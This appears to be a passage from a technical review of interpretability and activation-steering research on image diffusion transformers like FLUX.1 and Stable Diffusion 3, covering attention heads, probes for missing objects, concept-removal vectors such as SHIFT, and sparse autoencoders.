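One ordinary run provides all the data needed to calculate the direct effects of all 1,368 heads, but removing the heads one at a time would take far more computation. With the 64 prompts that *Stable Flow* used for layers, it would require generating 87,552 images, 24 times as many as the layer experiment.

### What heads attend to

*Seg4Diff* (2025) examines how image tokens attend to words in Stable Diffusion 3. The researchers add noise to a photograph, give the model a prompt that lists the objects in it, and assign each pixel to the object name that receives the most attention. Attention in layer 9, averaged over heads, gives the most accurate outlines. Individual heads in that layer cover different parts of an object. Some heads attend to the word "bear" from the animal's ears and others from its legs, and together they cover the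 whole animal.

The researchers also scored each head's outlines and measured the size of its value vectors. In layer 9, the values of text tokens are consistently large across heads. In layers 7 and 8, a few heads have large values for image tokens, and these heads also produce good outlines. The researchers suggest that these heads locate objects before layer 9 connects them to words.

If *Seg4Diff* and *Stable Flow* use the same block numbering, these are three of the four vital layers of Stable Diffusion 3 (0, 7, 8 and 9). Matching words to regions could then explain why bypassing them causes severe distortions. A further test supports this explanation for layer 9. Blurring the image tokens' attention to the text in that layer produced pictures unrelated to the prompt, while doing so in other layers did little harm. But the blur affected every head in the layer, so *Seg4Diff*'s only evidence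 about individual heads is their attention patterns and the sizes of their values. In FLUX.1-dev, blocks 12 and 17 behave most like layer 9, but of the two, only block 17 is a vital layer.

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *DiTFastAttnV2* that heads within a layer also differ in how they attend among image tokens. Some attend across the whole image, while others attend mostly to nearby tokens. This pattern hardly changes with the prompt, although attention involving text tokens does. Some heads give nearly the same output at consecutive denoising steps, while the output of others changes a lot. The earlier division of FLUX.1's layers into position-dependent and content-dependent ones may therefore average over heads that work differently.

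Zhang and colleagues used these differences to reduce computation. At each step, a head either runs in full, attends only to nearby image tokens and all the text, or reuses its output from the previous step. The method selects the option that needs the least computation while keeping the error in the heads' outputs within a set limit. On FLUX.1-dev at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, this removed 69% of the attention computation, while a score that predicts human preference stayed almost the same (0.2949 before, 0.2952 after).

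The images did change, however, and they changed more as the method removed more computation. Choosing a treatment for each head still preserved them better than treating all heads alike. On Stable Diffusion 3, reusing every head's output at every second step cut attention computation by 50% and gave an LPIPS distance of 0.323 from the original images. The head-by-head plan cut it by 63% with a distance of 0.266. These interventions test how accurately the network must compute each head, but they don't show what the head contributes to the picture.

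Attention weights are also an imperfect guide to where a concept appears. Helbling and colleagues compared two ways of locating a named object with FLUX.1-schnell. One uses attention weights, and the other uses the similarity between the attention outputs of the image tokens and those of the object's name. On a set of ImageNet photographs, the overlap with hand-drawn outlines was 59.9% for the weights and 71.0% for the outputs. The outputs may do better because they include the values that a token receives as well as the weights. The maps combine all heads, but the similarity is a dot product of vectors made of 24 head outputs, so before the final softmax it splits exactly into one term per head. Like a probe, the method shows what one can read from attention outputs, but it requires no training.

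### Detecting a missing object with probes

Image generators sometimes leave out things requested in the prompt. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Baek, Lew and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an object's text token contains information about whether the object is appearing in the image.

FLUX.1-dev generated images from prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book", and two vision models checked the finished images. The dataset includes only cases where the two models agreed. It has 822 examples covering 71 kinds of object, with 654 used for training and 168 for validation. For each kind, the object is present in half of the examples and missing from the other half, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting the word "car".

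For each of the 1,368 heads, a linear probe was trained on the key vector of the object's text token. The earliest and latest denoising steps were left out. The label is unreliable at the early steps, where the preview matched the final label in only 41% of cases, compared with 97% at the intermediate steps. The late steps mostly add fine detail, and the probes were less accurate there.

Probes in the early layers did little better than chance (50%). Accuracy rose in the middle layers, where the best head reached 91.0%, and the best 300 heads all exceeded 80%. With 168 validation examples, the standard error at 80% is about 3 percentage points, so luck can't explain 300 such heads. The top score is probably a little high because it is the best of 1,368 heads.

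The low accuracy in early layers suggests that the information comes from the image. The T5 embeddings are already present at block 0, so if the prompt's wording alone predicted omission, early probes should have detected it. The timing in one run with a car and a book is also consistent with this. The book became visible in the preview at the fourth step and the car at the fifth, and the probes' estimate for each object began to rise at the step when it appeared.

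It is less clear that the information belongs to particular heads. Keys are inputs to attention, and all 24 heads in a block compute theirs from the same text state. If that state encodes whether the car is present, many heads' keys will reflect it, regardless of what those heads do. Training a probe on the whole state would show whether the best heads' keys predict the car's presence any better than the state itself.

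### Restoring missing objects

Baek and colleagues then changed the keys. For each head, they subtracted the average key for present objects from the average key for missing objects, and scaled the difference to a unit vector $\theta$. During the first 15 of 30 steps, they added a multiple of $\theta$ to the object's key in the 300 heads with the most accurate probes. This pushed the key towards the "missing" state, on the theory that a stronger signal of absence would lead the model to draw the object.

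There may be a simpler explanation. Adding $\lambda\theta$ to a key changes its match with a query $q$ by

$$\frac{\lambda\, q^{\top}\theta}{\sqrt{128}}$$

and leaves the values unchanged. If the image tokens' queries tend to point along $\theta$, they will pay more attention to the word "car" and receive more of its content. Measuring attention to the word before and after the change would test this.

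The table gives the share of images that contain every requested object, for prompts in the style of GenEval, a benchmark for drawing named objects. The last column averages over prompts with two to six objects.

| Change to the object's keys | Two objects | Four objects | Six objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 300 heads with the best probes | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
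| All 1,368 heads | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 300 random heads | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 300 heads with the worst probes | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Best heads, random direction | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Best heads, opposite direction | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The choice of heads matters more here than the choice of layers did in the experiments on debiasing and amplified text. Random heads give about a quarter of the gain, while random layers usually gave more than half. A random set of 300 heads would include about 66 (22%) of the best 300, so those 66 could account for nearly all of the random set's gain.

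The best heads are mostly in middle layers, and many of the worst are probably in early ones, so comparing the two groups may partly measure differences between layers. A better control would use other heads from the same blocks as the best 300.

The effect depends strongly on which token's keys are changed. In 100 cases where FLUX.1-dev had left out an object, changing the keys of the missing object's token restored it 70% of the time. Changing the keys of the token for an object already present restored the missing one only 14% of the time.

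The best steps for intervening come earlier than the best steps for probing. The probes average 84% accuracy at intermediate steps and 77% at early ones. Yet changing the keys at the first five steps alone raised two-object accuracy to 0.88, while changing them only in the later part of the 15-step window gave 0.83. The composition is probably still easy to change at the start, before the image contains much for a probe to detect.

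The method also works on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where it raises average accuracy from 0.55 to 0.64. Its main side effect is that the model sometimes draws too many copies of an object.

### Amplifying heads to edit an image

In *HeadRouter*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2024) chose heads by how much their outputs change when the prompt changes. They built 500 pairs of prompts for each of eight kinds of content, including colour, shape, texture and style, and compared each head's outputs for the two prompts in a pair. A large difference counts as high sensitivity to that kind of content. Each prompt also contains a word from another category, which can differ within a pair, so a head's score for colour may partly reflect a change in shape.

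Dropping the most sensitive head visibly changed the corresponding property, and swapping its output between two images partly transferred the property. Removing a head is the right kind of test, but Xu and colleagues present the results as example pictures without scores, which don't establish how often the effect occurs or whether dropping another head would do the same.

Their editor, which runs on FLUX.1-dev, reconstructs the source image and generates the edited one side by side. It multiplies each head's output in the edited version by a weight:

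$$w_h = 1+\gamma\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(k(\tilde d_h-\delta)\big)$$

Here $\tilde d_h$ runs from 0 for the head whose output differs least between the two versions to 1 for the head whose output differs most. The constants $\gamma$, $k$ and $\delta$ set the size, steepness and position of the increase. Since the projection and gate are linear, weighting a head's output multiplies its contribution $c_i^h$ by the same weight.

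The editor scored higher than RF-Inversion, another editor for FLUX.1, on similarity to the source (0.919 against 0.903) and on match to the new prompt (0.320 against 0.310). But it also strengthens certain image and text tokens directly, and the separate test of head weighting again consists of example images. In one, a tennis ball turned into an apple without the weighting keeps some of its texture. It is therefore unknown how much of the improvement comes from the heads.

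### Guidance with weakened heads

*Fine-Grained Perturbation Guidance via Attention Head Selection* (Ahn, Kang et al., 2025) applies the idea behind layer-skipping guidance to single attention heads. Its method, HeadHunter, weakens a head by making each token attend only to itself, as in the milder form of layer skipping, and then steers generation away from the weakened prediction. This exaggerates whatever the head's attention normally contributes. In Stable Diffusion 3, doing this with one head in layer 11 consistently slants the image, while other heads make it darker or bluer. Combining the layer-11 head with one that affects lighting produces both changes. These effects are amplified, and a strongly exaggerated effect may be a poor guide to what a head does in normal generation.

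HeadHunter tries every head on a small set of prompts and keeps those that most improve a chosen score. For general image quality, weakening six selected heads worked about as well as, or better than, weakening all the heads in the best single layer. Each layer contained less than 12% of the selected heads. Only 2.9% of the heads selected for quality were in layers 16 and above, compared with 24.8% of those selected for particular styles. Ranking whole layers would miss much of this, because even layers that gave poor guidance as a whole contained useful heads.

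Some heads were useful only in combination. One head gave a blurry picture when used alone, but its group added a warm or pink tone when Ahn and colleagues combined it with heads they had already selected. HeadHunter can find such heads because it searches in rounds and tests each candidate together with those it has already chosen. Removing FLUX.1's heads one at a time could miss this kind of interaction, just as bypassing one layer at a time can miss two layers that do the same job.

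## Steering by adding vectors

Steering changes an image by adding a vector to the model's hidden states during generation. Chen and colleagues used it to reduce bias in FLUX.1-dev, and Baek and colleagues applied a similar method to attention keys.

The simplest way to get a steering vector is to compute a mean difference, though the vector can also be trained or taken from the features of a sparse autoencoder. A researcher runs the model on prompts that have some property and on matching prompts that lack it, records the states at one block, and subtracts the average state without the property from the average state with it. Suppose a state has only two numbers. Two prompts with the property give (5, 1) and (7, 3), and their partners without it give (2, 1) and (4, 3). The averages are (6, 2) and (3, 2), so the mean-difference vector is (3, 0). The second number cancels out because it varies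 between prompts in the same way in both groups.

Any other consistent difference between the two groups, such as prompt length, will end up in the vector too. The method also assumes that the same shift works for every prompt.

### How SHIFT builds its vectors

Konovalova and colleagues use mean differences to remove, add or replace concepts in FLUX.1. Their method, SHIFT, starts from pairs of prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". Both prompts in a pair run from the same starting noise. The team uses 20 pairs for a character, an object or an artist's style. For nudity it uses 135 pairs, which combine 15 descriptions of people with 9 contexts. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues introduced this design in *CASteer* (2026) for steering cross-attention.

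SHIFT records the text tokens' states at the output of each of the 19 double-stream blocks, at the first denoising step only. It computes a separate average for each text-token position $j$ and scales it to length 1:

$$\Delta_{l,j} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(X^{+}_{k,\,l+1,\,j} - X^{-}_{k,\,l+1,\,j}\big), \qquad u_{l,j} = \frac{\Delta_{l,j}}{\lVert \Delta_{l,j}\rVert}$$

Here $k$ runs over the $n$ pairs, and the plus and minus signs mark the prompts with and without the concept. With 19 blocks, 512 positions and 3,072 numbers per token, each concept requires about 30 million numbers, or 57 MB. SHIFT takes 8 to 16 minutes to prepare for a concept, while EraseAnything, which retrains part of the model, takes 48 minutes.

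Each vector is tied to a token position, so the fifth token of a new prompt gets the fifth vector, whatever the token is. In a short prompt, most of the 512 positions hold padding. In FLUX.2, the padding tokens carry most of the colour and style that the text stream picks up from a reference image. If FLUX.1 uses its padding similarly, the vectors at those positions may produce much of the steering effect.

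Using a separate vector for each position makes steering stronger. In a version that steers the attention output, separate vectors lowered the CLIP match between the images and the word "Snoopy" from 28.3 to 15.9, while a single vector averaged over all positions lowered it only to 22.8 at the same nominal strength. But the separate vectors also changed images of other subjects more, so part of their advantage may come from a stronger overall effect.

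### How strongly SHIFT steers

To remove a concept, SHIFT subtracts $\alpha u_{l,j}$ from each text token's state. To add one, it adds the same amount. It then rescales the state to its original length, so steering turns the vector without making it longer or shorter. The strength is a product of three numbers:

$$\alpha = \gamma\, c\, \eta$$

The user sets $\gamma$. The gate $c$ is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the prompt and of the concept's name, limited to the range from 0 to 0.15 in most of the FLUX.1 experiments. If the prompt is unrelated to the concept, $c$ is near zero and SHIFT has almost no effect. Without the upper limit, steering against nudity sometimes removed the whole person from the picture.

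The last factor comes from a linear classifier at each block, trained on the same prompt pairs. The classifier estimates the probability $p$ that the current text states contain the concept, and SHIFT converts this to odds, $\eta \approx p/(1-p)$, capped at 20. A probability of 0.5 gives a factor of 1, and 0.9 gives 9.

With $\gamma=225$, the median strength was 28 on prompts that named Snoopy and 1 on prompts about five other subjects, including Mickey Mouse and a dog. Konovalova and colleagues also tried prompts that avoid the name, to check whether SHIFT was little more than a keyword filter. For "Charlie Brown's dog", steering lowered the match with "Snoopy" from 24.6 to 17.0. They did not test prompts optimised to get past the gate.

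SHIFT also subtracts a mean-difference vector from the pooled CLIP embedding, which would otherwise carry the concept to every block through modulation. Steering only the pooled embedding lowered the match with "Snoopy" from 28.0 to 26.5. Also steering the text stream at a moderate strength lowered it to 18.7, so most of the effect came through the text stream.

### Steering the output or the update

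One could steer either a block's output or only its update. Konovalova and colleagues argue for steering the output. To illustrate their argument with single numbers instead of vectors, suppose that without the concept, a block receives 1, adds an update of 2, and outputs 3. With the concept, it receives 4, adds 3, and outputs 7.

Now suppose a researcher wants to turn the first run into the second. The two updates differ by 1, so steering the update raises it from 2 to 3. The output becomes 1 + 3 = 4, which is 3 short of the target of 7 because the update doesn't contain the difference between the two inputs. The two outputs differ by 4, so steering the output instead gives 3 + 4 = 7.

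The arithmetic is correct for one block, but SHIFT steers 19 blocks in a row. If the researcher had also steered the updates of all the earlier blocks, those blocks would have closed most of the gap, leaving only the difference between the initial T5 embeddings. Steering every output instead overshoots the target. Suppose the next block adds 1 in both runs, so that it outputs 4 without the concept and 8 with it. After the first correction, this block receives 7 and already outputs the target of 8. Adding its own output difference of 4 gives 12.

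SHIFT avoids this overshoot in practice because it scales its vectors to length 1 and sets the strength by hand. The argument therefore doesn't show that steering outputs is better in SHIFT, which would have to be tested experimentally.

The experiments compare steering the block's output with steering the attention output, which is only part of the update. At strengths that removed Snoopy about equally well, steering the block's output did much less damage to other subjects. The FID between original and steered images (lower means less change) was 40 for Pikachu and 37 for dogs when steering the block's output, compared with 74 and 56 when steering the attention output.

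Steering the block's output also removed slightly more nudity than steering attention did, with less loss of general image quality. The size of the quality difference is uncertain because the paper gives two FIDs, 33.9 and 68.7, for what appears to be the same attention-steering run.

### What SHIFT removes and what it costs

The main test uses I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A detector called NudeNet counts exposed body parts in the generated images. To measure side effects, Konovalova and colleagues also generated images for 5,000 ordinary captions, then measured how well the images matched the captions and computed their FID against real images. The table gives results for FLUX.1-schnell. The values of $\gamma$ with and without the gate aren't comparable, because the gate multiplies $\gamma$ by at most 0.15.

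| Steering | Detections | Match to caption (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 612 | 31.59 | 31.6 |
| With gate, $\gamma=225$ | 124 | 31.51 | 31.8 |
| With gate, $\gamma=250$ | 105 | 31.50 | 31.9 |
| Without gate, $\gamma=25$ | 112 | 31.42 | 32.2 |
| Without gate, $\gamma=30$ | 85 | 31.18 | 32.3 |
| Without gate, $\gamma=35$ | 52 | 30.84 | 32.5 |

Stronger steering removes more but makes ordinary images worse. The gate reduces this cost by leaving most ordinary prompts almost alone.

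NudeNet's count also includes feet, armpits and bellies, but the narrower count of breasts and genitals falls by the same proportion, from 200 to 34. The best competing method, which retrains the model, left 342 detections. Several competing methods were designed for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and have no recommended settings for Flux, so the comparison may overstate SHIFT's advantage.

On FLUX.1-dev, SHIFT reduced detections from 605 to 152 with vectors computed on dev, and to 156 with vectors computed on schnell. The nudity vectors from the two models have an average cosine similarity of 0.71, so distillation seems to have largely preserved this direction. SHIFT's lead over other methods is much smaller on dev, where the next-best method left 173 detections. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, SHIFT reduced detections from 267 to 29.

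SHIFT removes whole characters more easily than details. At $\gamma=250$ with the gate, the match with "Snoopy" fell from 28.0 to 14.4, while the scores of the five other subjects fell by at most 1.3. Removing glasses, hats and smiles from people was much less successful. Averaged over these three tasks, annotators still found the object in 49% of images at the highest strength, compared with 85% without steering. At that strength, the DINOv2 similarity of the rest of the picture to the original had dropped to 0.54. SHIFT steers the text stream, whose tokens have no position in the image, so it cannot directly confine a change to someone's face.

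Konovalova and colleagues also targeted seven kinds of inappropriate content at once by summing seven sets of vectors. The share of I2P images flagged as inappropriate fell from 40.6% to 14.0% on schnell and from 38.4% to 15.4% on dev. The side effects were larger than when removing nudity alone, especially on dev, where the score for matching ordinary captions fell from 30.9 to 28.6.

The vectors for these seven concepts may not point in seven separate directions. Across six of the categories, the average cosine similarity between vectors is 0.89, which the team interprets as evidence of one shared axis of inappropriate content. But all the vectors come from the same 135 prompts with a word or two added after a comma, so some of the similarity could come from adding any words at all. Vectors for harmless additions to the same prompts, such as "trees" or "wood", would show how much.

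The SHIFT paper stresses that the method leaves the concept in the model's weights. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the vectors, so the method suits a hosted service, where users can send prompts but can't change the code.

### Directions that depend on the image

SHIFT uses the same direction for every image. Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag, in *FluxSpace*, compute a new one for each image token, block and step of FLUX.1-dev. To add glasses to a portrait, they calculate the attention output for the image tokens three times: with the original prompt ($a$), with the edit prompt "eyeglasses" ($a_e$), and with an empty prompt ($a_\varnothing$). They treat the empty-prompt output as what the layer would contribute from the image alone, and remove the part of $a_e$ that points in the same direction:

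$$a_e' = a_e - \frac{a_e\cdot a_\varnothing}{\lVert a_\varnothing\rVert^2}\,a_\varnothing, \qquad \tilde a = a + \lambda\, a_e'$$

For example, if $a_\varnothing=(2,0)$ and $a_e=(3,1)$, the remaining direction is $(0,1)$. A mask limits the change to image tokens that attend strongly to the edit prompt. For changes to the overall look, such as turning a photograph into a comic, the method also shifts the pooled CLIP embedding.

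The evaluation compared *FluxSpace* with four other editing methods on 60 images and two edits, adding glasses and adding a smile. *FluxSpace* kept the pictures most similar to the originals, though some of the other methods matched the edit prompt better. Fifty people rated the results, and *FluxSpace* averaged 4.19 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for the next best method.

*FluxSpace* steers part of the update, so by the argument for SHIFT it should fall short of the target. That is probably an advantage here, because the full target state for the prompt "eyeglasses" would be a picture of eyeglasses, and the user wants the same person wearing glasses.

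In the residual stream, each block's output is part of the next block's input, so an attention layer cannot control image content in isolation from the blocks before and after it, contrary to another claim by Dalva and colleagues. Their method also computes a new direction every time, so their results do not show that "eyeglasses" has a fixed direction in the model.

Another approach keeps a fixed rule but lets the size of the shift depend on the current state. Linear-AcT, from *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024), rescales each number in a state before shifting it. Suppose a number ranges from 2 to 4 without a concept and from 5 to 6 with it. Adding the mean difference of 2.5 gives a range of 4.5 to 6.5, which is too wide. Halving the number and adding 4 gives 5 to 6.

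The researchers applied this method to the outputs of most residual layers in FLUX.1-schnell, and to the U-Net of Stable Diffusion XL, to control style and remove concepts. They report that the effect is consistently strongest when they apply the full map. Full strength is therefore a natural setting, whereas SHIFT users have to find a good $\gamma$ by trial.

### Constant vectors that imitate reinforcement learning

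In reinforcement learning, a model generates images, a scoring program rates them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring images more likely. Developers use it to improve, for example, the spelling of text in images. The improvement depends on the prompt, since one prompt might ask for a sign that reads "Deep Learning" and another for a poster titled "Fall Colors", so one might expect that no fixed vector could reproduce it.

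*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) tests this on six image models that other groups had tuned with reinforcement learning, four based on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and two on FLUX.1-dev. The team added one vector to the output of each block of the original, untuned model, with separate vectors for text and image tokens in the double-stream blocks. Apart from that split, every token, prompt and seed gets the same vectors. They change only between the first and second half of the steps and, in Stable Diffusion, between the runs with and without the prompt. The Stable Diffusion vectors contain 288,768 numbers, 1.5% of the number of weights that reinforcement learning had trained.

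As a baseline, the team ran the tuned and untuned models on the same noisy latents and computed the mean difference between their outputs at each block. It did this one block at a time, in order, with the vectors for earlier blocks already added, which avoids the overshoot in the earlier example (12 instead of 8).

The main method fits the vectors to the tuned model's output. The tuned model generates an image, and the team adds noise to it up to some level $t$. Both models then predict a velocity from this noisy latent $x_t$ and the prompt $y$. Training adjusts the vectors $s$ to minimise the squared difference:

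$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \hat v_{\text{untuned}+s}(x_t,t,y) - \hat v_{\text{tuned}}(x_t,t,y)\big\rVert^2$$

The models' weights stay fixed, and the fitting does not use the scoring program. The table shows how much of the tuned model's gain in score each kind of vector recovered on test prompts.

| Model | What the score measures | Mean-difference vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
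| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Human preference (PickScore) | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, tuned with fewer restrictions | Human preference (PickScore) | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Correct text in the image | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Correct objects (GenEval) | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (PickScore) | 64.7% | 90.0% |
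| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0% | 96.3% |

Human raters preferred images made with the fitted vectors to the untuned model's images in 60% to 64% of comparisons. They had no clear preference between images made with the fitted vectors and the tuned model's images. Random vectors of the same length made the images much worse. The fitted vectors also reproduced an unwanted side effect of tuning with PickScore. For a given prompt, the images from both the PickScore-tuned model and the steered model varied only about half as much as the original model's.

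Mean differences do worse than fitted vectors partly because they are too short. Stretching them to the same length raised the PickScore gain from 0.95 to 1.23, compared with 1.42 for the fitted vectors. For text in images, they also point in the wrong direction. When Meral and colleagues removed the component of the fitted vectors parallel to the mean differences, 96% of the gain remained. An average includes every consistent change in the states, even those with little effect on the picture, while the fit favours directions that change the velocity as intended.

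This may explain why the debiasing vectors of Chen and colleagues worked when they were trained but failed when they were computed as plain differences between hidden states. SHIFT avoids the problem of vector length because the user sets the strength, but its vectors could still point in the wrong direction.

The fitted directions aren't unique either. Two fits for text rendering, one starting from zero and one from the mean differences, achieved almost the same gain with vectors whose cosine similarity was only 0.33. We therefore can't call either set the model's direction for correct spelling.

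### How one vector can have a different effect on each prompt

The fitted vectors contain no information about the prompt, so the words on a particular sign must come from the untuned model. To find out how the vectors help, Meral and colleagues let one group of tokens in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium attend to keys and values from the untuned model instead of the steered one, while everything else stayed steered. They did the same with the models tuned by reinforcement learning.

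| Attention that uses the untuned model's keys and values | Text gain kept, steered | Text gain kept, tuned | PickScore gain kept, steered | PickScore gain kept, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From image tokens to text tokens | 20.5% | 26.4% | 10.5% | 24.5% |
| From text tokens to other text tokens | 93.6% | 89.6% | 43.8% | 40.9% |

Most of both gains disappeared when image tokens could no longer attend to the steered text tokens. When text tokens were instead blocked from attending to image tokens, at least 84% of every gain remained.

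In a further test, the team replaced the keys and values in the model tuned for text rendering with those from the untuned model with the fitted text vectors added. The tuned model kept 95% of its gain, compared with 44% when the team used the PickScore vectors instead. This shows that swapping keys and values does little harm in itself, and that the text vectors and reinforcement learning make similar changes to the keys and values the image tokens attend to.

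The formula for attention shows how a shift that is the same for every prompt can have effects that differ. Suppose image token $i$ gives a share $m$ of its attention in some head to text tokens. Let $\bar o^{\text{txt}}$ and $\bar o^{\text{img}}$ be the average values it reads from text and from image tokens, weighted by attention. Steering moves every text key by $\delta_{\text{key}}$ and every text value by $\delta_{\text{val}}$. The new share $m'$ and the change in the head's output are then

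$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = \frac{m}{1-m}\; e^{\,q_i^{\top}\delta_{\text{key}}/\sqrt{d_h}}$$

$$o_i' - o_i = (m'-m)\,\big(\bar o^{\text{txt}} - \bar o^{\text{img}}\big) + m'\,\delta_{\text{val}}$$

where $d_h$ is the number of dimensions in the head. Suppose the exponential equals 2. An image token that gave 20% of its attention to text has odds of 0.25. They double to 0.5, which is a share of 33%. A token that gave 2% now gives about 4%. The first token therefore changes much more than the second, and because the exponential depends on the query $q_i$, the factor of 2 will itself vary between tokens.

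The extra attention also brings in more of $\bar o^{\text{txt}}$, which depends on the prompt. It might carry the letters of "Deep Learning" for one prompt and "Fall Colors" for another. So a constant vector can improve the spelling of both by making the image tokens that draw the letters attend more to the text tokens.

The formula is a simplification, because normalisation in the real model turns a shared vector into somewhat different key and value shifts for each token. The formula also depends on joint attention. If image tokens attended only to text in a separate step, as they do in cross-attention, the same shift to every key would multiply all the weights by the same factor, which would cancel out in the softmax. When Meral and colleagues added a constant to the input of the keys in Wan2.1, a video model with cross-attention, they recovered none of the gain.

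### What the result leaves open about single concepts

Scores for spelling or human preference measure how well a model does over many prompts. The fitted vectors make an existing ability more reliable, while the prompt still supplies the content. Their success therefore doesn't show that concepts such as "dog" and "Van Gogh" each have a fixed direction.

Constant vectors do less well when the model has to learn something new. Meral and colleagues invented six people, fine-tuned a copy of FLUX.1-dev on ten pictures of each, and then fitted vectors to the result. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in facial similarity. A set of trained weights of the same size, whose effect can vary with the input, recovered 81% to 91%. The example images made with the vectors show someone with the right general appearance but a different face.

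SHIFT gives more direct evidence about single concepts, since its vectors remove Snoopy and leave Mickey Mouse mostly intact. But some of this selectivity comes from the gate, which keeps steering weak on prompts about other subjects, so the version without the gate is a better test of the vectors. At $\gamma=20$, that version lowered the CLIP score for "Snoopy" from 28.0 to 18.7. The other pictures also changed, but no other subject's score fell by more than 0.4, so the direction seems fairly specific to Snoopy.

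### Which steps, blocks and tokens to steer

Konovalova and colleagues varied where and when they steered against Snoopy on schnell, which takes four steps. The score, again the match with "Snoopy", was 28.0 without steering and 26.5 when they steered only the pooled embedding.

| Double-stream blocks | Steps | Match with "Snoopy" |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | All four | 21.7 |
| 6–12 | All four | 24.9 |
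| 12–18 | All four | 26.2 |
| All | First two | 18.8 |
| All | Last two | 26.5 |
| All | All four, using the first step's vectors | 18.7 |
| All | All four, with new vectors for each step | 18.7 |

Vectors from the first step work as well as vectors computed separately for each step. The table suggests this is because steering the text stream in the last two steps adds nothing to the effect of the pooled embedding, so it hardly matters which vectors SHIFT uses there. The paper's appendix gives the same explanation. Mazur and colleagues likewise find that the text stream's share of the influence on schnell's output falls from 90% at the first step to 5% at the fourth. The SHIFT team describes the success of first-step vectors as evidence that the model's representation of a concept is stable over time, but the directions drift, and they differ most from the first step's in the last two steps.

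Steering works best in the early blocks, at least for Snoopy. This is partly expected, since an early change can affect more blocks. The comparison may also understate how well steering can work in late blocks. SHIFT subtracts a vector of similar length at every block, so if the text states grow in norm with depth, the vector changes the direction of a late state less than that of an early one.

Meral and colleagues found a similar pattern in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with a different method and aim. They tested subsets of their fitted vectors. For text rendering, the full set gave a gain of 0.325. The vectors for the first half of the steps gave 0.309 on their own, and those for the second half gave 0.044. The vectors for the first 16 of the 24 blocks gave 0.323. Meral and colleagues cite SHIFT but did not rerun it, so their results support its choice of early steps and blocks but do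 not confirm how much it removes.

The evidence for steering text tokens is less clear. Using only the text vectors from the full set gave most of the gain, while using only the image vectors gave almost none for PickScore. But a new set fitted only for image tokens recovered 91% of the text-rendering gain and 85% of the PickScore gain. Vectors fitted for either stream can produce most of the gain, much as randomly chosen layers did surprisingly well in earlier steering experiments.

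The single-stream blocks in FLUX.1-dev also matter, although SHIFT does not modify them. With fitted vectors in the double-stream blocks only, the PickScore gain was 0.92, compared with 1.35 for the tuned model. Adding the single-stream vectors to all tokens raised the gain to 1.24. Adding them only to image tokens raised it to 1.05, while adding them only to text tokens lowered it to 0.62. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has no single-stream blocks, so the finding that most of the effect passes through the text tokens may not apply to this part of Flux.

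## Splitting the residual stream into learned features

A researcher must choose a property before computing a mean-difference or fitted vector. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of directions from the model's states, and the researcher then works out what each one represents. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko et al., 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the image tokens of FLUX.1-schnell. The standard method for training them on language models worked poorly at first because some numbers in Flux's residual stream vary much more than others.

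### A few dimensions hold most of the variance

The text tokens' states jump in size at block 18, the last double-stream block. This could partly explain why bypassing it changes the image so much, since doing so would remove an unusually large update to the text. The jump may also make the text tokens change more slowly afterwards, since each later update is a smaller share of the state.

Shabalin and colleagues also found that a few dozen directions, out of 3,072, account for most of the variance. These directions largely coincide with individual coordinates, so a few of the numbers in each state vary far more than the rest. An imbalance this large would be unusual in a language model. They suggest these numbers might encode CLIP embeddings, the noise, or position, but did not test this. FLUX.1 doesn't add position to the residual stream, so any positional information in these numbers must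 come from the blocks.

The imbalance is a problem for any method that treats all directions alike. Suppose a state has two numbers. The first has a standard deviation of 100 and is unrelated to the subject, while the second is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A cat state of (100, 1) and a dog state of (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998. The first number also accounts for 99.99% of the variance, so a reconstruction could leave out the second and still score almost perfectly. If Flux's text states are similarly unbalanced, a few large dimensions could also inflate the cosine similarities between SHIFT's vectors.

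### Training a sparse autoencoder on Flux

The autoencoder gives each feature a score, keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero. It then rebuilds the state from the features that remain:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is an image token's state, $z$ holds the features' activations, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat x$. The autoencoder that the team examined most closely has 64,000 features and describes each token with $k=64$ of them. Most of the training used block 18, but the team also trained autoencoders at blocks 9, 28 and 37.

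On the raw states, over 99% of the features were dead, meaning they almost never ranked among the top $k$. The large dimensions produce most of the squared error, so training favours features that point along them. A feature that never ranks in the top $k$ doesn't affect the output, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. Adding a loss term to revive dead features did not solve the problem. These autoencoders could explain more than 60% of the variance with fewer than 1,000 live features, so explained variance is a poor measure of how much of the dictionary is in use.

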